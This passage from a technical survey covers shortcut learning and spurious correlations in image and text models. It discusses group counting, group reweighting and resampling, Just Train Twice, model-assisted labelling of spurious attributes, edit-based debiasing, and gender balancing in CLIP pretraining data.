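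The objection that nothing is spurious without a task is stronger against remedies that remove a feature than against those that only break a correlation. Even breaking the correlation discards useful information, because ducks really do spend time on water, and a model that knows this will do better on a blurred photograph of a lake.

### How many groups there would be

Balancing requires a list of things to balance, and the list grows quickly. With $c$ classes and $k$ attributes that take two values each, there are

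$$c\times 2^k$$

groups. Waterbirds has $2\times 2=4$. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and ten attributes there would be 1,024,000. Four hundred million images, about the size of the training set of OpenAI's CLIP, would provide some 390 per group if they were spread evenly.

Shortcuts exist where attributes correlate with classes. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for studying two shortcuts at once. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on an urban or country background beside an urban or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, which makes eight groups. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Within each class, both therefore match in 90.25% of the images, only the background is mismatched in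 4.75%, only the object is mismatched in another 4.75%, and both are mismatched in 0.25%.

With ten attributes and 400,000 images per class, the same arithmetic gives one group of about 239,000 images in which all ten attributes match. A group with five particular mismatches has an expected 0.1 images. Of the 1,024 groups in each class, 638 have five or more mismatches, and nearly all of these would be empty.

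This is a worst case, since only the attributes that the model uses need to be balanced. But someone has to know which ones those are, and the watermark shortcut shows how easily people can miss one. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or of a contact person there. None of the validation images of cartons has one. When the researchers added a transparent watermark to every validation image, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

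They found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION. Adding the watermark raised three zero-shot CLIP models' accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. The evidence is thinner for CLIP than for ResNet-50, because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so a 12-point gain is six pictures. The three models' overall accuracy fell by 3.6 to 4.9 points, though some of that drop may come from writing across the object. Still, a list of spurious attributes drawn up in advance would probably not have included the contact details of carton factories.

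### What the data cannot settle

An algorithm generally can't work out from the data which features are spurious. Suppose a dataset of bird photos has two features, the bird's shape and the background, and each agrees with the label in 90% of examples, independently of the other given the label. It could be that the shape will keep agreeing with the label wherever people use the model and the background won't, or the reverse. Both cases produce the same dataset, so any algorithm will give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. More examples don't help, because they only make the estimates of the two agreement rates more precise.

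If data from several sources, such as scans from different hospitals, are divided by source, an algorithm can look for features whose link with the label holds in every source. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that learning such features without the division is impossible unless the algorithm has additional information or built-in assumptions. They also give a method that infers the division from auxiliary information, with necessary and sufficient conditions for it to succeed.

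The impossibility result rules out a method that finds the stable features from images and captions alone, with no assumptions, however much data it has. But an image on the web also comes with a URL and often a date, and either could serve as auxiliary information if the conditions hold.

Some methods identify shortcuts from a network's early mistakes, on the common assumption that networks learn shortcuts first because they are easier. This often works when there is one shortcut. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues measured how often an ordinary network's predictions agreed with each of three cues. After one pass through the data, the predictions agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6% of the time. After a second pass, both figures were roughly 71%. A method that relies on early mistakes will therefore find the background or the object depending on when the mistakes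 are collected.

If a shortcut holds in every training example, there are no early mistakes to look at and no minority group to upweight. For example, if every waterbird in the training data is on water, the group of waterbirds on land is empty, so reweighting can't help. Nearly empty groups cause similar trouble. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 8,000 small images with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint pattern. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time, so the expected number of images with all four reversed was $8{,}000\times 0.05^4=0.05$. Worst-group accuracy was 0% with ordinary training, 34.4% with group DRO using full group labels, and 43.6% with last-layer retraining, compared with about 73% achievable from the animals alone.

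### Group labels for choosing a model

Many methods that train without group labels still need them to choose their settings, as both Alavi and Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, point out. UrbanCars shows why. Just Train Twice trains a first model briefly and then trains a second with extra weight on the first one's mistakes, and its user has to decide how long "briefly" is. Li and colleagues tried one pass and two:

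| First model trained for | Accuracy on ordinary data | Loss when the background is wrong | Loss when the object is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Ordinary training, no remedy) | 97.6% | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| One pass | 95.9% | 8.1 points | 13.3 points |
| Two passes | 94.6% | 23.3 points | 5.3 points |

Someone who sees only the first column of accuracies would choose ordinary training, someone with background labels would choose one pass, and someone with object labels would choose two passes. The training procedure needs no group labels, but checking whether it worked requires them.

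This is easier for a foundation model in one respect, because validation needs far fewer labels than training. A developer could label a few thousand images by hand for a shortcut that someone already suspects, though those labels would not protect against shortcuts nobody has thought of.

### Choosing the wrong groups

A developer with plenty of group labels can still divide the data by the wrong attribute. Alloula and colleagues describe a real case in which a chest X-ray model was more accurate for one sex than the other. Balancing the data by sex didn't help. Researchers later found that the X-rays of men and women differed in how often they showed chest drains and ECG wires, and that the model was using these as signs of disease.

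The researchers recreated this structure in four datasets. In each, an attribute $A$ correlates with the label, and the correlation holds in 95% of examples with one value of a second attribute, $S$, and 80% of examples with the other. In the chest X-ray dataset, the label is fluid around the lungs, $A$ is a pacemaker and $S$ is the patient's sex. They trained 306 models in all, using four mitigation methods and many ways of forming the groups.

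Grouping by $S$ alone made performance on balanced test data worse than no mitigation in 10 of 16 experiments, even though the models were visibly less accurate for one value of $S$. Averaged over Group DRO and resampling, accuracy for the half of $S$ with lower accuracy was 70.5% with no mitigation, 69.9% with groups based on $S$ and the label, and 77.9% with groups based on $A$ and the label. Balancing by $S$ helped only when the groups also included $A$, and then only slightly, raising accuracy from 77.9% to 79.2%.

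Reweighting gives every example in a group the same weight, so it can undo a correlation only if the groups separate the examples that follow it from those that break it. Groups of men and women contain both kinds. Models tended to do better with groupings that could bring the training data closer to the balanced test distribution, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.97.

This matters for pretraining because the attributes people are most likely to label at web scale are the socially important ones, which may not be the ones the model uses. More encouragingly, splitting the groups further did no harm, and mislabelling up to a tenth of the examples did little. A developer who is unsure which attribute matters could therefore use several, even with imperfect labels. However, the experiments only went from four groups to eight, far short of a million.

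### Models as labellers

Since CLIP is good at recognising backgrounds, it can label them. Setlur and colleagues turned this into a method called Prompting for Robustness. A user describes the spurious attribute in words, and a foundation model predicts its value for each example in a labelled dataset. Each combination of label and predicted attribute forms a group. Group-robust training then fits a small classifier on fixed features from a pretrained network. The table gives worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks. In MNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is the presence of words such as "no" and "never".

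| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, predicting the label | 59.4 | 77.7 | 59.3 | 76.5 |
| Zero-shot, predicting the spurious attribute | 90.6 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 92.4 |
| Classifier with ordinary training | 70.7 | 54.8 | 61.4 | 67.3 |
| Prompting for Robustness | 91.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 | 81.3 |
| Group DRO with human group labels | 93.2 | 90.8 | 80.2 | 81.5 |

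The predicted labels are nearly as useful as human ones, with a loss of at most 2.7 points. They also work where no public labels exist: after GPT-4V marked chest drains in 2,400 X-rays, the method raised worst-group accuracy in diagnosing a collapsed lung from 51.8% to 68.6%. Telling the model to ignore the attribute was much less reliable. It gained nine points on CelebA, lost six on CivilComments and made little difference on the other two datasets.

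Larger models are better at labelling spurious attributes. In the CLIP and Pythia families, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank with scale when models predicted the spurious attribute, but not when they predicted the label. The Pythia language models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

The method supplies an attribute's value for every example, but a person has to name the attribute, and the target comes from the labelled dataset. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge both needs. The method therefore helps people who adapt a foundation model to one task, but it doesn't change pretraining.

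In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled pretraining data themselves for one kind of attribute. Their copy of LAION-400M holds 375.7 million of the original image–caption pairs. A detector found the people in the images, three multimodal models labelled samples of the detections, and the researchers trained classifiers on the cases where the models agreed. The classifiers then assigned a perceived gender and a perceived race or ethnicity, or "unclear", to 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images. On held-out examples, the gender classifier was 97.2% accurate and the race classifier 87.4%. The race classifier agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

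The researchers used these labels to compare the data with the models. For each of 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they found the pictures whose captions contained the word and, among those showing only women or only men, computed the share showing women. They then measured whether CLIP's embedding of the word lay closer to pictures of women or of men. In a linear fit, the share of women explained 57% to 71% of the variation in this measure across words, depending on the test pictures. A similar comparison for the image generator Stable Diffusion gave 63% to 64%.

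Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as co-occurrence in the data predicting 60–70% of gender bias. The figure describes variation between words, so balancing the data would not necessarily remove 60–70% of the bias. They did not retrain any model on rebalanced data, and the Stable Diffusion models had learned from a related, larger collection. Still, the fit is close enough to make the pretraining data the first place to look for the source of the bias.

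The annotations weaken the premise that pretraining has no groups. A caption word can serve as the target and a classifier can supply the attribute, which gives groups such as "sailor, woman", but somebody has to choose each pair of word and attribute. The counting problem also returns. Two genders and seven racial categories give 14 identities, which with 2,261 words make 31,654 combinations. The race results were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with people who were not white.

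### Having a model name the shortcut

The next step is to automate naming the attribute, which *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does for text classifiers with a language model. The model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for instance whether the second sentence contains "never". The method then uses a statistical test to keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

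An association in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it, so a further step edits the pattern out while keeping the meaning and checks whether the prediction changes. Of ten rules found in MNLI, nine passed this test for the language model BERT and six for its successor RoBERTa. The rules that pass become group labels, since the code can quickly sort the entire training set.

On CivilComments, refitting the last layer with these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-made group labels. The rules recovered all eight of the benchmark's identities except "male" and "female", although none had been supplied. On MNLI, refitting the last layer didn't help, and other methods that used the rules did better.

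In a control experiment on film reviews, the statistical test flagged ten words in each of two review collections as strongly associated with the label. Five of the words in one collection and eight in the other appeared in enough examples to be tested, and none turned out to be a shortcut. As Ravuru and Srivastava put it, such words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures. No statistic on the data could have distinguished "wonderful" in a review from "never" in MNLI. Distinguishing them required an edit that preserved the right answer, and so depended on somebody's definition of the right answer. The control used one model and one training run.

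The approach is also limited to patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes topic, tone and most of what matters in images. Its statistical test needs labels, but some of the data used to train language models have them. When developers fine-tune a model on human preferences, every answer is labelled as chosen or rejected. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the discovery steps on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of such preferences, and found that these labels were associated with length, formatting and apologetic refusals. They did not test whether any model relies on these associations. In the safety part of the benchmark, a refusal may well be the right answer, so a person still has to decide which associations are spurious.

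### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Suppose that people and models together have named some of the shortcuts but not all. Li and colleagues found that fixing a known shortcut can then make an unknown one worse, and they named the problem after the fairground game in which hitting one mole brings up another. On UrbanCars they gave the remedies group labels for both shortcuts or for only one. The results for Group DRO are typical:

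| Labels available | Loss when only the background is wrong | Loss when only the object is wrong | Loss when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Background and object | 10.9 points | 3.6 points | 16.4 points |
| Background only | 4.2 points | 26.9 points | 56.5 points |
| Object only | 31.4 points | 0.5 points | 54.9 points |

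When the labels covered only the background, the drop in accuracy from a wrong object more than doubled. This happened with all four methods that used labels. The effect was much smaller on ImageNet. For example, training on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 points to 36, a difference of three pictures.

Alavi derives a rule for when the effect occurs. In the simplest version, an input has one core feature and several shortcuts, each of which points to the right label with some probability $q$, independently of the others once the label is known. The salience of a feature is its log-odds,

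$$s=\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A logistic classifier trained on enough data adds up the saliences of the features that point to one label and subtracts those that point to the other. Take a group in which the core feature points to the right label. For each shortcut $j$ that nobody has neutralised, let $\epsilon_j$ be $+1$ if the shortcut points to the right label in this group and $-1$ if it points to the wrong one. The margin for the group is

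$$M=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{j}\epsilon_j s_j,$$

and the classifier is right when $M$ is positive.

Suppose the core feature is right 85% of the time, which gives a salience of 1.735, and each of two shortcuts is right 90% of the time, which gives 2.197. When only shortcut 1 is reversed, the margin is $1.735-2.197+2.197=1.735$, and the answer is correct. If the classifier then stops using shortcut 2 because it has been neutralised, the margin becomes $1.735-2.197=-0.462$, and the answer is wrong because shortcut 2 no longer cancels the error from shortcut 1. When both shortcuts are reversed, neutralising shortcut 2 raises the margin from $-2.659$ to $-0.462$. Neutralising a shortcut always improves the worst case in this way, though here the answer is still wrong. The UrbanCars results have the same pattern, since partial labels reduced the loss when both cues were wrong.

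In the example, making the classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on data like the training data. The original classifier follows the majority of its three features and is right 96.3% of the time. With shortcut 2 neutralised, it follows shortcut 1 and is right 90% of the time. With both neutralised, it is right 85% of the time, but reversing a shortcut no longer causes errors. A developer who judges a model by average performance on web-like data will conclude that each step made the model worse.

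The classifier gets all these groups right as soon as the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined, so not every shortcut has to be neutralised. If the core feature were right 95% of the time, its salience would be 2.944, and neutralising either shortcut would be enough. This helps somewhat, given the number of possible attributes, but it requires knowing which shortcuts are strongest.

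The theory describes a linear model with independent features, and the tests on deep networks are small. In one, Alavi pasted birds onto backgrounds and added a watermark as a second shortcut. Neutralising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was reversed. Results for CLIP's image network, fine-tuned on the same task, changed in the predicted directions. In a version of the cats and dogs experiment with eight shortcuts, the remedy covered four, and accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups where only the other four were reversed. Alavi, the paper's only author, discloses that AI tools helped to develop the theory and draft the proofs, so independent checking would be welcome.

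### Edits in place of groups

Alavi's method, PEEL, does not use groups. It changes a suspected shortcut in the training images, such as by swapping the background, and keeps the label. A validator, which can be another model, rejects edits that have damaged the object. PEEL then measures how much each kind of edit changes the model's output, compared with edits known to be harmless. It retrains the model on the edited images to make its answers stable. The method works even when the data contain no waterbirds on land, because an edit can create them.

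| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 |
| Last-layer retraining, with group labels | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 |
| PEEL, exact edits | 94.0 | 94.1 | not available |
| PEEL, edits proposed and made by models | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 |

Exact edits beat the methods that use group labels, but they are possible only because researchers assembled these two benchmarks from parts that can be separated again. For ordinary photographs, a generative model has to make the edits, and the results are far weaker. On CelebA they were no better than those from ordinary training.

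Mistakes by the validator also reduce accuracy. In the watermark experiment, with only the background neutralised, Alavi let 5% of the edits replace the bird with one of the other class while keeping the old label, and worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The model tolerated more of these errors when both shortcuts were neutralised.

To judge an edit, the validator needs to be told which part of the image the label describes, so the method still depends on a task. In pretraining, the caption would have to take the label's place. If an editor replaces the marsh behind the mallard with a forest, the caption about the marsh becomes false and someone has to rewrite it. The new pair would then suit both the birdwatcher and the conservation officer, because it breaks the link between duck and marsh without hiding either. Current editing tools cannot yet do this reliably. In Alavi's tests,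 only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background, so many of the rewritten captions would describe a forest when the picture still showed a marsh.

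## Reweighting: making rare examples count for more

When a developer knows the groups, the simplest remedy leaves the images as they are and changes how much each one counts. Reweighting replaces the plain average of the losses with a weighted one, in which example $i$ has the weight $w_i$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

Statisticians use such weights to learn about one population from a sample of another. An example's importance weight is its frequency in the population of interest divided by its frequency in the sample. If all $G$ groups ought to be equally common, the frequency of interest is $1/G$. The frequency in the sample is $n_g/n$, which gives every example in group $g$ the weight

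$$w_g=\frac{1/G}{n_g/n}=\frac{n}{G\,n_g}.$$

### Group weights on Waterbirds

| Group | Images | Share of the ordinary loss | Weight per image | Share of the weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.34 | 25% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.5 | 25% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 21.4 | 25% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1.1 | 25% |

A waterbird on land now counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land. This can be done with loss weights, which multiply each example's loss by its weight, or with resampling, which leaves the losses unchanged and draws the rare examples more often. The average training step is the same, but the individual steps differ. With loss weights and random batches of 64 images, about 47% of batches contain no waterbird on land, and when one does appear, its weight produces a very large step. Resampling puts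 about 16 of them in every batch, which means drawing each of the 56 images about 21 times in the number of steps that would normally make up one pass through the data.

Either way, the training signal gets noisier, because a quarter of it now comes from 56 images. The effective sample size measures the cost. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average as precise as the weighted one:

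$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{G^2}{\sum_g 1/n_g}.$$

The second form holds for group-balancing weights. For Waterbirds it gives $16/0.02452\approx 652$, so in this sense the 4,795 images count as 652. The figure is low mostly because the smallest group has only 56 images. Even with unlimited images in the other three groups, it could not exceed $16\times 56=896$. Discarding images at random until every group has 56 would also balance the data but leave only 224.

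### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, reweight without group labels on the training data. Their method, which came up in the discussion of UrbanCars, has four steps:

1. Train an identification model in the ordinary way for $T$ passes through the data. On Waterbirds, $T$ was 60.
2. Collect the training examples that this model misclassifies. They form the error set $E$.
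3. Put $\lambda$ copies of each example in $E$ into a new dataset, with one copy of every other example. On Waterbirds, $\lambda$ was 100.
4. Train a final model on the new dataset in the ordinary way.

The final model therefore minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

If the identification model trains for too long, it fits every example, including those that break the shortcut, and the error set is empty. On Waterbirds, the final worst-group accuracy was high when $T$ was between 40 and 60 and dropped outside that range.

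Liu and colleagues report how often each group appears in the error set, from which one can work out roughly what the final model sees:

| Group | Training images | Of these, in the error set | Copies in the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,900 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 7,000 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 4,900 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,500 |

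The error set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but over half of it consists of waterbirds on water, whose background suggests the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the identification model misclassifies these because waterbirds of any kind are rare. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. In the new dataset, the share of waterbirds shown on water drops from 95% to about 75%, and the share of landbirds shown on water rises from 5% to about 64%, so the background is now weak evidence about the type of bird. But the effective sample size is only about 355, roughly half that of exact group weights.

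| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

These gains came with a drop of 1.5 to 7.6 points in average accuracy. They disappeared when Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was then 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both below the table's figures for ordinary training. On Waterbirds, though, a validation set a tenth of the usual size, about 120 labelled images, was enough to choose the settings.

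Step 2 makes this method hard to use in pretraining, even setting aside the compute needed to train twice. A misclassified bird is a fairly good sign that a shortcut has failed, but a language model mispredicts a large share of tokens simply because text is unpredictable. The error set would probably consist largely of names, numbers and typos.

### Networks that fit every example

Weights change what a model learns when it can't reduce the loss on some examples without increasing it on others. After ordinary training on Waterbirds, a classifier that uses only the background gives an image with water an 85% chance of showing a waterbird, since 1,057 of the 1,241 such training images do. With group-balancing weights, the figure is 50%, and the background no longer helps it classify the bird. But a network that can tell every training image apart can bring all the losses close to zero at once,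 whatever the weights are.

A linear classifier shows what happens to the weights in that case. Let $m_i$ be the margin by which it gets example $i$ right, measured with its parameters scaled to length one, and let $c$ be their actual length. Once every example is on the correct side, the loss on example $i$ is about $e^{-cm_i}$, and training can keep lowering it by making $c$ larger. With a weight, the loss becomes

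$$w_i\,e^{-c m_i}=e^{-c\left(m_i-\frac{\log w_i}{c}\right)}.$$

Weighting an example by $w_i$ has the same effect as reducing its margin by $(\log w_i)/c$. A weight of 62 reduces the margin by 0.41 when $c=10$ and by 0.004 when $c=1{,}000$. As $c$ grows, the classifier converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on the examples' positions, not their weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether real networks behave like this. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. Networks with 17 different weightings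 agreed on 82% of test labels on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The 82% comes from majority votes over nine runs, which remove some random disagreement. The effect of weighting also faded when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of the phenomenon.

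A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, as the formula suggests, because it stops $c$ from growing. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, also restored some of it, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton find this unsatisfactory because the strength of the weighting then depends on an unrelated setting that nobody knows how to choose. Just Train Twice shows the same dependence. Its best penalty on Waterbirds was 10,000 times the best one for ordinary training.

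### Class balancing and model size

Larger networks fit their training data more easily, so one might expect reweighting to become less useful with scale. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) cite a 2020 finding by Sagawa and colleagues that is consistent with this: widening a ResNet-18 lowered its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. That experiment used ordinary training on imbalanced classes. LaBonte and colleagues instead fine-tuned pretrained models of 3.4 to 101 million parameters and balanced the classes, which requires no group labels.

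LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways to balance classes: discarding examples of the larger class, sampling the smaller class more often, and giving the smaller class more weight in the loss. On CelebA and CivilComments, where one class is about six to eight times as large as the other, the second and third methods raised worst-group accuracy at first. As training continued, that accuracy collapsed and ended up no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models memorised the rare group within the smaller class, such as blond men. They trained for longer than usual, about three times as long on CelebA, and well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse.

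Discarding examples worked well on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Matching the number of landbirds to the number of waterbirds means keeping only three in ten landbirds. This leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, which creates another small group. Waterbirds and CivilComments did best with a mixture of methods, which discards examples until the class ratio is 2:1 or 3:1 and then balances the classes by drawing extra examples from the smaller one. The mixture reached 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments. Plain discarding reached 74.1% on CelebA. On all three datasets, choosing a method by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, led to the same choice as using worst-group accuracy.

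With suitable balancing, larger models usually had better worst-group accuracy. The gains were up to 12 points for models that fit their training data perfectly and up to 40 for models that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, increasing model size either made no difference or reduced worst-group accuracy, most severely on CivilComments. No size of BERT fit MultiNLI perfectly, and worst-group accuracy there rose greatly with model size. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that modern language datasets are too complex for standard models to fit exactly. One dataset and one family of models is weak evidence for this, but the conclusion is plausible for web text, which is far larger and more varied than MultiNLI.

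### Weights in a single pass

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *CLIP the Bias* that reweighting can work in pretraining because the model passes over its billions of examples too few times to fit them perfectly. A perfect fit is also impossible because many captions suit the same photograph and many words can follow the same sentence, so the weights affect which examples the model fits more closely.

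Large weights weaken this argument. Suppose a group makes up one in a thousand of 400 million image–caption pairs. Giving it the same total weight as all the other pairs requires a weight of 500 per pair. Resampling would then show the model each of the 400,000 rare pairs 500 times in a nominal single pass, which risks the memorisation that a single pass prevents. Loss weights avoid the repetition, but individual rare pairs would cause steps 500 times the usual size. The effective sample size would be about 1.6 million, or 0.4% of the data, compared with 13.6% for Waterbirds.

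A weight of 10 would be much safer and would raise the group's share from 0.1% to about 1%. Reweighting in pretraining is therefore most promising for groups that are uncommon but not very rare. Whether moderate weights are enough to remove a shortcut has to be tested by experiment. Experiments so far have used either small image collections with known groups or web-scale collections with a different measure of success.

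### Resampling without labels

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, resampled groups during self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without labels or captions. Their main method, SimSiam, makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it in different places, and trains the network to give both copies similar embeddings. They used the group labels only to choose which images to train the network on. They then froze the network and used a group-balanced dataset to train a linear classifier on its embeddings, so any remaining weakness should come from pretraining.

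The table gives worst-group accuracy after pretraining on the original data and on three resampled versions. "Matched" means the groups have the same proportions as in the validation set.

| Dataset (spurious attribute) | Original | Matched | Large groups cut down | Small groups repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (gender) | 77.5 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| Coloured MNIST digits (colour) | 80.7 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 75.4 |
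| MetaShift cats and dogs (indoors or outdoors) | 42.3 | 38.5 | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 (coloured lines) | 43.4 | 35.2 | 29.0 | 24.1 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 48.0 |

Resampling made results worse in nine of the 15 comparisons, and the losses were much larger than the gains. The networks started from random parameters, and their average accuracy on the original Waterbirds data was 50.7%, about what guessing between two classes would achieve. On MetaShift it was 55.8%. These networks learned too little about birds or pets to show whether resampling helps them learn more. A linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, by far the largest of the five datasets, repeating the small groups helped by about four points. The clearest evidence against resampling comes from the two datasets with artificial colours.

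Hamidieh and colleagues explain the failures by what the alterations do to the images. A crop of a duck on a lake may leave out the duck, and the remaining patch of water could just as well come from a picture of a landbird on a lake. Because the network learns to give copies of the same image similar embeddings, such crops pull the two pictures together. To measure how easily this happens, the researchers trained classifiers to tell pairs of groups apart and tested them on altered images. The error rate, which they call connectivity, shows how often the alterations make two groups hard to distinguish:

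| Dataset | Same spurious attribute, different class | Same class, different attribute | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.3 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| MetaShift | 16.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 |
| Coloured MNIST | 31.6 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| CelebA | 10.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

On Waterbirds, the alterations obscure the difference between two kinds of bird more than twice as often as the difference between two backgrounds. Balancing the groups doesn't change this, because a crop can cut the duck out of an image regardless of how many duck images there are.

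Suppose, in a simplified model, that all four groups are the same size. Let $r$ be the strength of the link between two images that share both the kind of bird and the background, $b$ if they share only the background, $k$ if they share only the kind of bird, and $d$ if they share neither. A form of contrastive training then represents the background with magnitude $\sqrt{r+b-k-d}$ and the bird with magnitude $\sqrt{r+k-b-d}$. When $b$ exceeds $k$, the background is the more prominent feature, even though the data are balanced.

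This model retains both features, so a linear classifier trained on balanced data could still detect the bird. The model explains why resampling leaves the background dominant, but not why the classifiers did so badly afterwards. It also applies less directly to CLIP, which matches an image with a caption instead of with another crop. In CLIP, a comparable link would come from captions that mention the lake but not the bird.

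Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, report more success with weights that need no group labels. They noticed that images which break a spurious correlation are slower to learn. After each pass they measure the similarity $s_i$ between the embeddings of two altered copies of image $i$, averaged over recent passes. A low value means that the network has not learned the image well yet. The probability of drawing the image in the next pass is proportional to

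$$h(s_i)=\max\bigl(0,\; s^*-\gamma(s_i-s^*)\bigr),$$

where $s^*$ is a low percentile of all the similarities and $\gamma$, usually above 1, sets how strongly the method favours slow images. Images that the network already handles well enough get a probability of zero until their similarity falls again.

On a version of CIFAR-10 in which each of the ten classes has its own type of image corruption, this raised accuracy on balanced test data from 44.1% to 48.0% when 95% of the images followed the pattern, and from 23.0% to 24.2% when 99.5% did. It also produced small gains with three other pretraining methods. The choice of pretraining method mattered more than the sampling, since a method called DINO reached 52.8% without the sampling. On CelebA, the share of blond men the classifier found rose only from 37.2% to 38.9%. In a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays, recall for the oldest patients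 rose from 31.6% to 34.8%.

These results contradict those of Hamidieh and colleagues less directly than it seems. Zhu and colleagues trained their linear classifiers on the same skewed data as the networks, left out Waterbirds as too small, and mostly measured something other than worst-group accuracy. Their method also adjusts the weights continually, whereas fixed group proportions don't change with the network's performance. Constant adjustment has risks, though. When Liu and colleagues updated the error set of Just Train Twice every 10 passes, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50. On web data, an example the network learns slowly may be a rare case or just a bad one, such as a corrupted file, and Zhu and colleagues' method would favour both.

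### Balancing a billion image–caption pairs

*CLIP the Bias* comes much closer to real pretraining. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained over 150 CLIP models, each on one billion pairs from WebLI, a web-scale collection, and balanced perceived gender in the data. They distinguish two kinds of bias. Let $s_k$ be 1 if an example shows attribute $k$, such as a perceived woman, let $\pi_k$ be the desired frequency of that attribute, and let $y_r$ be 1 if the example belongs to occupation $r$. Representation bias in the data is

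$$\max_k\left|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}[s_k]\right|,$$

the largest gap between an actual and a desired frequency. Association bias is

$$\max_{k,r}\left|\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=0]\right|,$$

the largest difference in how common an occupation is with and without the attribute. If 80% of the people in a collection are men, it has representation bias. If pilots are more common among the men than among the women, it has association bias, which is a spurious correlation for anyone who wants the model to recognise pilots.

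Their balancing algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching or M4, looks for a weight $q$ for each example such that

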